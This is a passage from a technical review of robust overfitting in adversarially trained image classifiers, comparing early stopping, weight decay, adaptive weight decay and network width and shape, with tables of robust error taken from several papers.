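- cutout, which blanks out a random square patch of each training image;
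- mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels;
- semi-supervised training, in which an ordinary classifier labels 500,000 extra images and half of every batch comes from them.

The results for the penalties, cutout and mixup are the best from the range of strengths tried for each. The early-stopping row gives the result for the network chosen using 1,000 validation images.

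| Method | Final robust error | Best robust error | Final clean error | Clean error at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 55.2% or 51.4% | 46.4% | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% |
| Semi-supervised | 47.1% | 40.2% | 23.0% | 17.2% |

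Early stopping beats the ℓ2 penalty by 8.3 points if the penalty's final error is 55.2%, and by 4.5 points if it is 51.4%. Rice and colleagues give the first figure in the main table of their preprint and the second in its appendix. The first is likelier. The published ICML version still has 55.2% in its main table and text, and the appendix gives the rise in error as 8.8 points, which is exactly the difference between 55.2% and 46.4%. The main table gives the rise as "55.2", which must be a misprint. Some doubt remains because their tests included the default weight decay, and a ResNet-18 in their logs with that setting ended at 51.9%. However, that run lasted only 110 epochs, and its error might have risen with more.

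The final errors in the table support the paper's claim. No other remedy beat early stopping when the network was trained to the end. Semi-supervised training came within 0.2 points on average, but its robust error still varied over a range of almost 10 points after the training error had levelled off. Cutout and mixup were about 2 points behind early stopping, and the two penalties were much further behind.

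Cutout added nothing to early stopping, measured by the error at the best checkpoint. The ℓ2 penalty and mixup lowered that error by 0.3 and 0.4 points, less than the standard error of 0.5 points on 10,000 images. The ℓ1 penalty raised it by 1.9 points. Only the extra images clearly helped, lowering it by 6.5 points.

In the semi-supervised run, the smoothed error curve is fairly flat, so there is little overfitting for early stopping to prevent. Its benefit there comes from selecting a good epoch when the error fluctuates, so a validation set is useful even when a method has eliminated robust overfitting. An epoch of this training also takes as much computation as two ordinary ones.

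All of these networks used some other regularisation. The early-stopped network trained with the default weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so "early stopping alone" means early stopping on top of moderate weight decay. Each row comes from a single run, with averaging only over the last five epochs.

### The cost in clean error

The early-stopped ResNet-18 misclassified 18.2% of clean images, compared with 15.7% for the network that trained to the end with the ℓ2 penalty. Whether 2.5 points of clean error are worth the gain in robustness depends on how often someone attacks the classifier. If a share q of its inputs are adversarial, early stopping gives fewer errors overall when

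$$18.2\,(1-q)+46.9\,q \;<\; 15.7\,(1-q)+55.2\,q$$

which holds for q above 2.5/(2.5 + 8.3), or about 23%. If the ℓ2 network's final robust error was really 51.4%, the threshold is about 36%. A developer who expects attacks to be rare would make fewer mistakes with the fully trained network.

The increase in clean error from early stopping varies by setting. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, stopping raised clean error by only 0.5 points and cut robust error by 8.2 points, so the threshold falls to about 6%. On CIFAR-100 with the ℓ2 budget and on ImageNet, the best checkpoint also had lower clean error than the final one.

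Early stopping can be combined with an ℓ2 penalty. The best checkpoint under the penalty had a robust error of 46.4% and a clean error of 14.9%, making it as robust as the early-stopped network and 3.3 points better on clean images. Rice and colleagues judged the combinations by robust error, which the penalty reduces by almost nothing. It may usefully reduce clean error, although a difference between two single runs can partly reflect which epoch happened to be best.

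### A second test with nineteen methods

Stutz and colleagues give a broader comparison. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with PGD, then repeated the training with 18 changes, and measured robust error with AutoAttack on the first 1,000 test images. The final network is the one at the end of training. They chose the early-stopped network using 500 other test images, so the selection should not make its reported error too low.

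| Method | Final robust training error | Final robust test error | Early-stopped robust test error | Gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.0 |
| Cyclic learning rate | 35.4% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 0.0 |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of image transformations) | 47.9% | 54.0% | 53.5% | 0.5 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 43.1% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.7 |
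| Label noise (some wrong labels) | 30.0% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 0.7 |
| Weight clipping (a cap on weight size) | 39.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 15.8% | 56.7% | 53.4% | 3.3 |
| Self-supervision (an added task without labels) | 45.0% | 57.1% | 56.8% | 0.3 |
| Weight decay | 32.8% | 58.1% | 54.8% | 3.3 |
| Entropy-SGD (optimiser that favours flat minima) | 46.1% | 58.6% | 56.9% | 1.7 |
| MiSH activation | 5.3% | 59.8% | 53.7% | 6.1 |
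| "Late" multi-step learning rate | 18.4% | 59.8% | 57.8% | 2.0 |
| SiLU activation | 5.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 6.3 |
| Weight averaging | 10.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% | 7.0 |
| Larger training budget, 9/255 | 11.1% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 7.1 |
| MART | 20.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 6.3 |
| GeLU activation | 3.2% | 61.1% | 56.7% | 4.4 |
| Label smoothing (less certain labels) | 8.0% | 61.2% | 54.0% | 7.2 |
| PGD training (baseline) | 10.7% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 8.2 |

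MiSH, SiLU and GeLU are smooth replacements for the usual activation function, which has a kink. Adversarial weight perturbation trains the network on worst-case changes to both its weights and its input images.

Early stopping lowered the baseline's error by 8.2 points, from 62.8% to 54.6%. The drop was the same size on Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet, but this is a coincidence, since the networks, schedules and attacks all differ. Used alone, four methods ended below 54.6%: extra images at 48.9%, the cyclic learning rate at 53.6%, AutoAugment at 54.0% and adversarial weight perturbation at 54.3%. Errors measured on only 1,000 images are noisy, so the last three are best treated as level with early stopping. Extra images beat it by 5.7 points, much more than the noise.

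Weight decay alone gained 4.7 points, a little over half as much as early stopping. This gain is hard to interpret because Stutz and colleagues give the baseline's weight decay as 0.005, ten times the value Rice and colleagues used. If that is not a misprint, the baseline already had strong weight decay. The three smooth activations gained 1.7 to 3.0 points.

The ranking of the methods changes when every network is stopped early. Weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average, was only 2.8 points better than the baseline at the end of training but had the second-lowest error with early stopping. Weight clipping was among the best methods without early stopping but 1.9 points worse than the baseline with it. TRADES's lead over PGD training shrank from 6.1 points to 1.2, close to the 1.1 that Gowal and colleagues measured.

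Stutz and colleagues also sorted the 19 methods into three groups by their final error. Early stopping lowered the worst group's average error from 61.0% to 54.4% and the best group's from 54.3% to 53.6%. Without the method that used extra images, the best group also averages 54.4% after early stopping. Much of the difference between these methods at the end of training came from how much each had overfitted.

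The training errors show the same pattern. The seven methods that gained less than a point from early stopping all ended with a robust training error of 30% or more. They kept the network from fitting its training set, so early stopping had little overfitting to prevent. The networks with smooth activations ended with training errors of 3% to 6% and gained 4.4 to 6.3 points.

### What early stopping gains with newer methods

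The strongest recent challenge to early stopping comes from a change of optimiser. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* trains Wide ResNets and vision transformers with several optimisers at an ℓ∞ budget and measures their error under an ℓ∞ attack. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes the directions of each weight update orthogonal. AdamW adapts the step size for each weight. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, which requires computing the gradient twice per step.

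| Network | Optimiser | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet (34 layers, width 10) | SGD | 55.9% | 62.8% | +6.9 |
| | AdamW | 57.5% | 58.6% | +1.1 |
| | Muon | 53.3% | 56.2% | +2.9 |
| | SAM | 53.9% | 53.8% | −0.1 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | SGD | 69.0% | 73.9% | +4.8 |
| | Muon | 69.6% | 80.1% | +10.4 |
| | SAM | 71.9% | 71.5% | −0.4 |

On the Wide ResNet, SAM without early stopping beat SGD with it by 2.1 points. On the transformer, early-stopped SGD was 2.5 points better than SAM. SAM avoided robust overfitting in both cases, but that alone did not give the most robust network. (AdamW training failed on the transformer, with a robust error of about 87% at either checkpoint.)

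The same paper has an extreme example of robustness lost by the last checkpoint, in a wider network trained with Muon against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks together. Between its best and last checkpoints, the network's error rose from 60.0% to 62.1% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 52.3% to 88.9% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total change across all pixel values. A developer who monitored only the ℓ∞ error would have had little warning. If a network has to withstand several kinds of attack, validation needs to include them all.

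Early stopping also gains less when training schedules are short. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks for 110 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, so training ended ten epochs after the first cut. Under 10-step PGD, MART's robust error rose only from 45.2% at the best checkpoint to 45.6% at the final one. A method that included adversarial weight perturbation had 43.6% at both. These results do not show that either method resists overfitting, because the schedule left little time for it.

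Some methods look much better than PGD training only when compared at the last checkpoint. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, which gives the attacker and the developer separate objectives and does not suffer from robust overfitting. It clearly beat PGD training, TRADES and MART at the end of training, but was only comparable to them when their checkpoints were chosen on a held-out validation set. BETA-AT therefore removes the need for early stopping and its validation images, but gives no extra robustness over early-stopped training.

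Early stopping is now so common that many baselines include it without comment. *ExGrad* (2026) reports every result from the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. For one CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, PGD training gave a robust error of 46.6% under 20-step PGD and 50.9% under AutoAttack. Using the same selection rule for all methods keeps the comparison roughly fair, but selecting on the test set still favours methods whose error fluctuates from epoch to epoch. Rice and colleagues had urged researchers six years earlier to use validation sets instead.

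## Weight decay

Weight decay was one of the weaker remedies in Rice and colleagues' comparison and lowered the error of the best checkpoint by only 0.3 points. But the early-stopped network in that comparison already used moderate weight decay. Training with less can reduce robustness by more than most new methods improve it, and early stopping does not recover the loss.

### The update

Weight decay in its usual form adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. The gradient of this term is λw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

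$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\big(\nabla L(w_t)+\lambda w_t\big)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ and then applies the ordinary gradient update. A weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it away from zero.

With a learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, each step multiplies a weight that has no gradient by 1 − ηλ = 0.99995. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps of 128 images, so the weight would shrink by about 2% per epoch. Most adversarial training also uses momentum, which carries nine-tenths of each update into the next and so makes the steady effect of weight decay ten times as large. The shrinkage is then about 18% per epoch, and it falls to 2% when the learning rate drops to 0.01.

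Weight decay is traditionally thought to help because a network with small weights cannot change its output sharply between similar inputs, which makes individual training images harder to memorise. This explanation is incomplete for most of the networks in this report.

### Batch normalisation and the effective learning rate

Residual networks usually follow each convolutional layer with batch normalisation. For each output w·x of the layer, this step subtracts the batch mean μ and divides by the batch standard deviation σ. Multiplying the weights by a positive constant c multiplies all three quantities by c, which then cancels:

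$$\frac{c\,(w\cdot x)-c\,\mu}{c\,\sigma}=\frac{w\cdot x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Weight decay can therefore seem to have nothing to act on, a paradox that *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) points out. (The cancellation is almost exact in practice, because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

The scale of the weights still affects training. Doubling w leaves the loss unchanged but halves the gradient. At the same learning rate η, the update is then half as large and w is twice as long, so w turns through a quarter of the angle. Only the direction of w affects the output, so the speed of learning depends on the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖².

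The gradient is also at right angles to w, because moving along w does not change the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step without weight decay gives

$$\|w-\eta g\|^2=\|w\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2$$

where g is the gradient. The weights grow at every step, and the effective learning rate falls. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured a tenfold fall over the first 50 epochs of a run without weight decay. With weight decay, the effective rate stayed roughly constant between the scheduled drops.

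Weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared norm at each step. The norm stops changing when this equals the growth η²‖g‖², which happens when

$$\frac{\eta\|g\|}{\|w\|}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

The left side is the angle, in radians, by which one step turns the weights. For η = 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ it is 0.01, or about 0.6 degrees. Cutting λ to 10⁻⁴ reduces the angle to 0.0045, so the network learns a little less than half as fast. Momentum changes these numbers, but the weights still turn more slowly when λ is smaller.

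Several papers tested whether weight decay acts through the effective learning rate in ordinary, non-adversarial training. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concluded that it does in normalised networks, where the penalty has no regularising effect of its own. *Norm matters* (2018) switched weight decay off, corrected the learning rate at each step to imitate its effect on step size, and reached accuracy similar to training with weight decay throughout.

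*Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) shows that changes to the learning rate can fully reproduce weight decay. The vector (1 − ηλ)w − ηg points in the same direction as w − ηg/(1 − ηλ), so a step with decay gives the same direction as a step without decay at a slightly higher learning rate. According to the same paper, with too much decay the weights approach zero, the effective learning rate grows without limit and training fails.

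Weight decay can still reduce overfitting by raising the effective learning rate. A higher rate increases the effect of random differences between batches, and *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* describes this noise as a regulariser.

The cancellation also does not cover every parameter. No normalisation follows the last layer of a typical classifier, so decay there limits the size of the scores and therefore the network's confidence. Batch normalisation also has a learned scale and shift. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* found that decaying these helps only in certain architectures, such as ResNets, and only when the model already overfits. An adversarially trained ResNet on CIFAR-10 meets both conditions, but Rice and colleagues left the scale and shift out of their penalty.

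### Raising λ above the usual value

Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the weight decay coefficient λ set to 5 × 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻³, 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. The networks trained with smaller values overfitted. With the larger values, robust test error matched robust training error, but only because both were high. At λ = 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, every step halves the weights before the gradient is applied, so the network can hardly learn. No value removed robust overfitting without greatly reducing robustness.

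The paper gives two different values for the best setting, 5 × 10⁻³ in one place and 5 × 10⁻² in another. Its sweep of the ℓ1 penalty, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³, showed the same pattern. The two weaker penalties allowed overfitting, while the two stronger ones closed the gap between training and test performance by making the network fit worse.

This is good evidence that a stronger penalty cannot replace early stopping. The lowest value in the ℓ2 sweep was 5 × 10⁻⁴, the default for the early-stopped baseline, so the sweep does not show the effect of weaker penalties.

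### Lowering λ below it

Pang and colleagues tested the lower range of weight decay, using the three values found in the 21 adversarial-training papers they surveyed: 10⁻⁴ (four papers), 2 × 10⁻⁴ (nine) and 5 × 10⁻⁴ (eight). They trained Wide ResNets at these values on CIFAR-10 and measured robust error with AutoAttack. For PGD training and TRADES, they took the checkpoint with the lowest error under 10-step PGD, so their results already included any benefit from early stopping.

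| Training method | Network (layers, width) | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 2 × 10⁻⁴ | λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34, 10 | 53.6% | 51.3% | 47.8% |
| PGD | 34, 20 | 52.4% | 51.0% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 34, 10 | – | 49.1% | 46.2% |
| TRADES | 34, 20 | – | 48.8% | 45.8% |
| Single-step training (15 epochs) | 34, 10 | – | 57.0% | 55.9% |
| "Free" training (24 epochs) | 34, 10 | – | 55.8% | 54.3% |

"Free" training saves time by using each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update.

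Raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ cut the robust error of the narrower PGD-trained network by 5.8 points under AutoAttack and by 7.2 under PGD, while clean error stayed between 13.9% and 14.1%. Pang and colleagues found that λ also made little difference to the final clean error in ordinary training.

Increasing weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ was enough to put TRADES back at the top of the AutoAttack ranking for networks trained without extra data. A Wide ResNet of width 10 averaged 46.1% robust accuracy over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The best earlier entry reached 46.3% with a network twice as wide.

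These results are consistent with Rice and colleagues' sweep, whose smallest λ was 5 × 10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues measured a steep rise in robust error below that value, although the two papers used different networks. The sweep missed the range where λ is too small, which made weight decay look weak. It also moved mostly in tenfold steps, which Pang and colleagues criticised as coarse. Weight decay adds little to early stopping when the starting value is good, but a network with too little weight decay loses several points of robust accuracy that early stopping cannot recover.

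### Why an earlier learning-rate drop did not help

With small λ, networks learned faster at first but also began to overfit earlier. To lower the learning rate before overfitting started, Pang and colleagues moved the drops from epochs 100 and 105 to epochs 40 and 45 for the networks with λ of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. These networks caught up with the one trained with λ of 5 × 10⁻⁴ in clean accuracy but not in robustness.

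The early drop is probably not the reason, since Rice and colleagues found that the timing of the drop hardly matters. The networks with small λ seem to have already been less robust before they began to overfit. Pang and colleagues' plots fit this explanation, since they show the decision boundary further from the images at λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ than at smaller values.

A low effective learning rate could explain the loss of robustness at λ = 10⁻⁴. If so, the network should regain its robustness when trained at a higher nominal rate. A rate of 0.5, for example, would give the same ηλ as the usual settings of η = 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues did not test that combination. Rice and colleagues tuned the learning rate but held λ at 5 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. Their results suggest that the usual settings are close to good ones, but do not separate the effect of the learning rate from any other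 effect of weight decay.

The best λ also depends on the rest of the set-up. Pang and colleagues had to use λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ with several activation functions that can output negative values, because 5 × 10⁻⁴ gave much worse networks.

### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed λ has to work throughout training, even though the gradient of the loss changes a great deal. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, tuned the fixed value much more finely than Rice and colleagues had, training a Wide ResNet (28 layers, width 10) on CIFAR-10 with 17 values between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻³. As before, small values led to overfitting and large ones prevented the network from fitting the data. Even at the best value, 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, robust validation loss rose late in training.

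Their alternative is to hold constant the ratio between the two parts of the update, the pull of the penalty and the push of the cross-entropy gradient. This determines λ at each step t:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

where λ_awd is the chosen ratio, usually about 0.022. If the weights have norm 10 and the gradient has norm 1, then λ_t is 0.0022. If the gradient shrinks to 0.2, λ_t falls to 0.00044. Each training step goes as follows:

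1. Attack the batch and compute the cross-entropy on the adversarial examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy alone.
3. Calculate λ_t from the formula.
4. Smooth it by taking 0.9 of the new value and 0.1 of the previous average.
5. Update the weights with the smoothed λ, treating it as a fixed number.

The method adds almost no computation, because training already includes step 2. Treating λ as a constant avoids computing second derivatives. Ghiasi and colleagues' intuition is that the penalty becomes strong when the gradient is large, which keeps the network out of steep, narrow minima, and weak when the loss is nearly flat.

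If normalisation followed every layer, the network's output would not depend on the scale of its weights. Under adaptive decay, the weights' shrinkage from decay and growth from gradient steps would then balance when each step turned the weights by 2λ_awd, or 0.044 radians, whatever the learning rate. With the best fixed λ and a learning rate of 0.1, the angle would be 0.013 radians. Real runs have momentum and a falling learning rate, so they never settle exactly at this balance. Still, the analysis is consistent with the paper's finding that in ordinary training on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 1.0, which is far too high for that dataset, adaptive decay gave 22.4% clean error and fixed decay gave 92.1%.

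The next table compares the best fixed λ with the best adaptive setting on six datasets. Ghiasi and colleagues stopped every run early, using 10% of the training images for validation, and measured robust error with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Best fixed λ | Robust error, fixed | Robust error, adaptive | Weight norm, fixed | Weight norm, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 54.8% | 50.0% | 35.6 | 7.1 |
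| CIFAR-100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5% | 72.9% | 51.3 | 13.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 83.3% | 80.3% | 25.6 | 15.0 |
| SVHN | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.8% | 52.9% | 102.1 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 21.3% | 20.8% | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Flowers | 5 × 10⁻³ | 67.7% | 60.8% | 19.9 | 13.9 |

Adaptive decay was better on all six datasets, and clean error also fell on all but Flowers. On CIFAR-10, clean error fell from 15.7% to 12.9%. The best fixed λ varied by a factor of 10,000 between datasets, so a value that works on CIFAR-10 may be far from the best value for another dataset.

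Ghiasi and colleagues also note that the adaptive networks often had a lower fixed-decay loss, although they had not been trained to minimise it. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.08, against 0.58 for the network trained on that loss. Most of this difference is in the penalty. With λ = 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, the fixed-decay network's weight norm of 35.6 adds 0.56 to the loss, and the adaptive network's norm of 7.1 adds 0.02. The remaining cross-entropy is about 0.02 for fixed decay and 0.06 for adaptive decay, so the adaptive network fits its training data less closely. Since normalised layers can shrink without changing their output, a lower total is weak evidence of a better solution.

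### Why the baseline is weak

The fixed-decay baseline's 54.8% error is 7 points worse than Pang and colleagues' result with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, and even the adaptive network's 50.0% is 2.2 points worse. Pang and colleagues' network was slightly deeper, with 34 layers instead of 28, but size cannot explain the gap, because their much smaller ResNet-18 reached 51.5%.

The learning-rate schedule is a likelier cause. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the rate along a cosine curve over 200 epochs, and Rice and colleagues had found that a cosine schedule gives a worse best checkpoint than a sudden drop. Training length matters as well. Ghiasi and colleagues retuned the fixed λ for several lengths on CIFAR-10 and kept the adaptive setting the same:

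| Epochs | Robust error, fixed λ | Robust error, adaptive λ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.0% | 50.5% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 53.4% | 48.8% | 4.6 |
| 200 | 54.3% | 50.0% | 4.3 |
| 300 | 55.5% | 51.2% | 4.3 |

The baseline got steadily worse with longer training, despite early stopping. (Its 200-epoch error differs from the 54.8% above because the two figures come from separate runs.) Three smaller differences probably also hurt it: 5,000 fewer training images, a weaker 7-step attack in training, and a 3-step attack for choosing the checkpoint.

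Much of adaptive decay's gain therefore seems to come from repairing the damage done by a long, smooth schedule. Whether it would improve on Pang and colleagues' set-up is less clear. Ghiasi and colleagues reached 46.0% on a 32-layer Wide ResNet, but they also switched to ASAM, a variant of the SAM optimiser, so the improvement may not come from weight decay. The best fixed λ also depends on the optimiser. On CIFAR-100 with ASAM, raising λ from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻³ cut robust error from 77.5% to 73.6%.

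Adaptive weight decay helps most where overfitting is worst. On CIFAR-10 it gained 0.5 points at a budget of 2/255, 2.3 at 4/255 and 4.9 at 8/255. On ImageNet, where Ghiasi and colleagues used "free" training and the network underfitted, the best robust error was 73.3% with fixed decay and 73.2% with adaptive decay.

One of their experiments suggests that adaptive decay does more than set the effective learning rate. LARS is an optimiser that scales each layer's step to the size of its weights, so λ should have much less influence on how fast the direction of those weights changes. Yet adaptive decay helped about as much with LARS as without it, reducing a ResNet-18's robust error from 56.7% to 53.2% with LARS and from 56.8% to 53.1% with ordinary SGD. The extra effect may come from the parameters that normalisation does not cover, but they did not test this.

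### The opposite result in ordinary training

Without adversarial training, a small λ can make a network harder to attack if the attacker cannot see its weights. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and tested them against two attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The transfer attack makes adversarial examples on ten substitute networks and tries them on the target. The query attack runs Square Attack on the target itself, with 500 queries.

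| Target | λ | Clean error | Error under transfer attack | Error under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 13% | 59% | 74% |
| One network | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 100% | 72% |
| One network | 10⁻² | 21% | 89% | 84% |
| Three networks, each trained on a third of the data | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% | 38% | 64% |
| Three networks, each trained on a third of the data | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% | 94% | 54% |

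The single network's 59% is the lowest result in a noisy series, and the neighbouring values of λ gave 73% and 82%. The benefit was more consistent across small values of λ for the ensemble of three networks, which averages their scores.

Zimmer and Karame attribute the difference between the transfer and query attacks to smoothness. A smaller λ regularises less, so the loss curves more sharply around each image. The network's gradients then have little in common with those of the attacker's smoother substitutes, and fewer adversarial examples transfer. An attacker who can query the network does not need this similarity and can exploit the sharper curvature.

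The advantage of a small λ therefore comes from the attacker's poor information about the network. PGD and AutoAttack use the network's own gradients, so the advantage should not carry over to the errors in the rest of this section. Adversarial training was also better against both of Zimmer and Karame's attacks, with errors of 31% under the transfer attack and 32% under the query attack. Their best single network, after a search over λ, learning rate, momentum and batch size, had errors of 49% and 70%.

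## Network architecture as a regulariser

Weight decay limits how large a network's weights can grow, while the architecture determines how many weights there are and what the network can compute with them. A change of architecture may lower the robust error at the best checkpoint, or it may only reduce the rise in robust error with further training, most of which early stopping already avoids.

### Width and double descent

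Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10. A network of width 10 has ten times as many channels in each layer as the basic design. The robust errors here are under 10-step PGD:

| Width | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% | 7.0 |

Doubling the width gives the network about four times as many weights. This lowered the error by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and by 2.6 points at the final one. Early stopping helped much more, as the narrower network's best checkpoint had an error 5.6 points lower than the wider network's final checkpoint.

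As width increased over the full range, the final error fell, rose and then fell again, which is double descent with width in place of training time. The usual explanation is that a network just large enough to fit its training set can do so in only a few ways, most of which perform poorly on new images. A much larger network can fit the data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to end at a smoother one. In these experiments the second fall began at a width of about 5, well before the networks could fit all their attacked training images.

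Robust test error came down again as networks got wider, but not as they trained for longer, although longer training also lets a network fit more. At every width, the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error had a higher robust training error than the final one. The double descent curve compares the final checkpoints of networks of different widths, each of which had already lost robustness during training. Rice and colleagues conclude that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena.

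A small network can help prevent overfitting. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES with its own 100-epoch schedule, a ResNet-18 showed no loss of robustness. The same network overfitted on a longer schedule, and a Wide ResNet overfitted on both.

### Retuning the loss for wider networks

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that wider networks had lower clean error but also lower perturbation stability, which is the share of images whose predicted label does not change under attack. Both matter because a network is robust on an image only if it labels the image correctly and keeps that label under attack.

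The balance depends on β, the weight of the TRADES penalty, which Wu and colleagues write as λ (unrelated to weight decay). They trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, three times for each setting, and measured robust error under 20-step PGD.

| β | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52.2% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| 9 | 52.0% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| 12 | 52.1% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| 18 | 53.0% | 44.6% | 43.6% |
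| 21 | 53.7% | 44.7% | 43.9% |

At β = 6, the value in the original TRADES paper, width 10 was no better than width 5. The best β was 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. With each network at its best β, width 10 was 0.8 points better than width 5. Zhang and colleagues had tuned β on a small network and used the same value for a wide one, which lowered the wide network's result by about 2.3 points.

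The effect was larger for PGD training. Wu and colleagues split its loss into the clean loss and the extra loss that the attack causes, and raised the weight of the second part. The width-10 network's robust error fell from 49.9% at the ordinary weight of 1 to 44.2% at a weight of 2, the highest they tried.

Their explanation is that wider networks have steeper loss surfaces. If L is the steepest slope of the loss within the perturbation budget ε, an attack can raise the loss by at most εL. For fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, they prove an upper bound on this slope that grows with the square root of the width, so doubling the width raises the bound by about 40%. The bound does not determine how steep a real network is, but they also measured the slope in Wide ResNets during training and found it was generally larger in the wider ones.

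Tuning β on a wide network takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to tune it on a very thin network, record the ratio of clean loss to penalty at the end of training, and adjust β while training the wide network to maintain that ratio. For width 10, this took 50 GPU hours instead of 192 and gave nearly the same robust error (43.5% against 43.6%).

These results concern the best error. Wu and colleagues halved the learning rate every epoch after epoch 75 to prevent overfitting, so their networks had little chance to lose robustness afterwards.

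### Where to place the weights

A Wide ResNet has three stages of residual blocks. Each new stage works on a smaller feature map with twice as many channels, so the last stage holds about three quarters of the weights. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether this distribution of weights suits adversarial robustness. They trained 125 versions of a 34-layer network of width 10 on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per stage, and attacked them with 20-step PGD.

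The number of weights was a poor guide to robustness. Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than others with 20 million. The standard design, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third, with about half as many weights as the standard design.

Narrowing the last stage worked about as well. Cutting its width from 10 to 4 reduced robust error from about 48% to 45% and the number of weights from 46 million to 17 million. But removing the last stage altogether made the network 2 points worse than the standard design.

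Huang, Wang and colleagues give an explanation similar to Wu and colleagues'. Wider and deeper networks can change their output more sharply, and the last stage is closest to the output. Narrowing the first stage reduced how sharply that stage's output could change, but not how sharply the whole network's output could.

They then scaled the new design up to 68 million weights and compared its error under AutoAttack with that of a standard network of the same size, a 34-layer Wide ResNet of width 12. The comparison includes both the best and final checkpoints, so it distinguishes a lower best error from a smaller rise in error afterwards.

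| Training method | Network | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Standard | 50.8% | 53.9% | 3.1 |
| PGD | Reshaped | 50.0% | 53.3% | 3.3 |
| TRADES | Standard | 48.2% | 51.5% | 3.4 |
| TRADES | Reshaped | 46.5% | 49.1% | 2.6 |
| MART | Standard | 48.8% | 52.3% | 3.5 |
| MART | Reshaped | 47.5% | 50.1% | 2.6 |
| Self-training, 500,000 extra images | Standard | 39.0% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
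| Self-training, 500,000 extra images | Reshaped | 38.4% | 38.5% | 0.1 |

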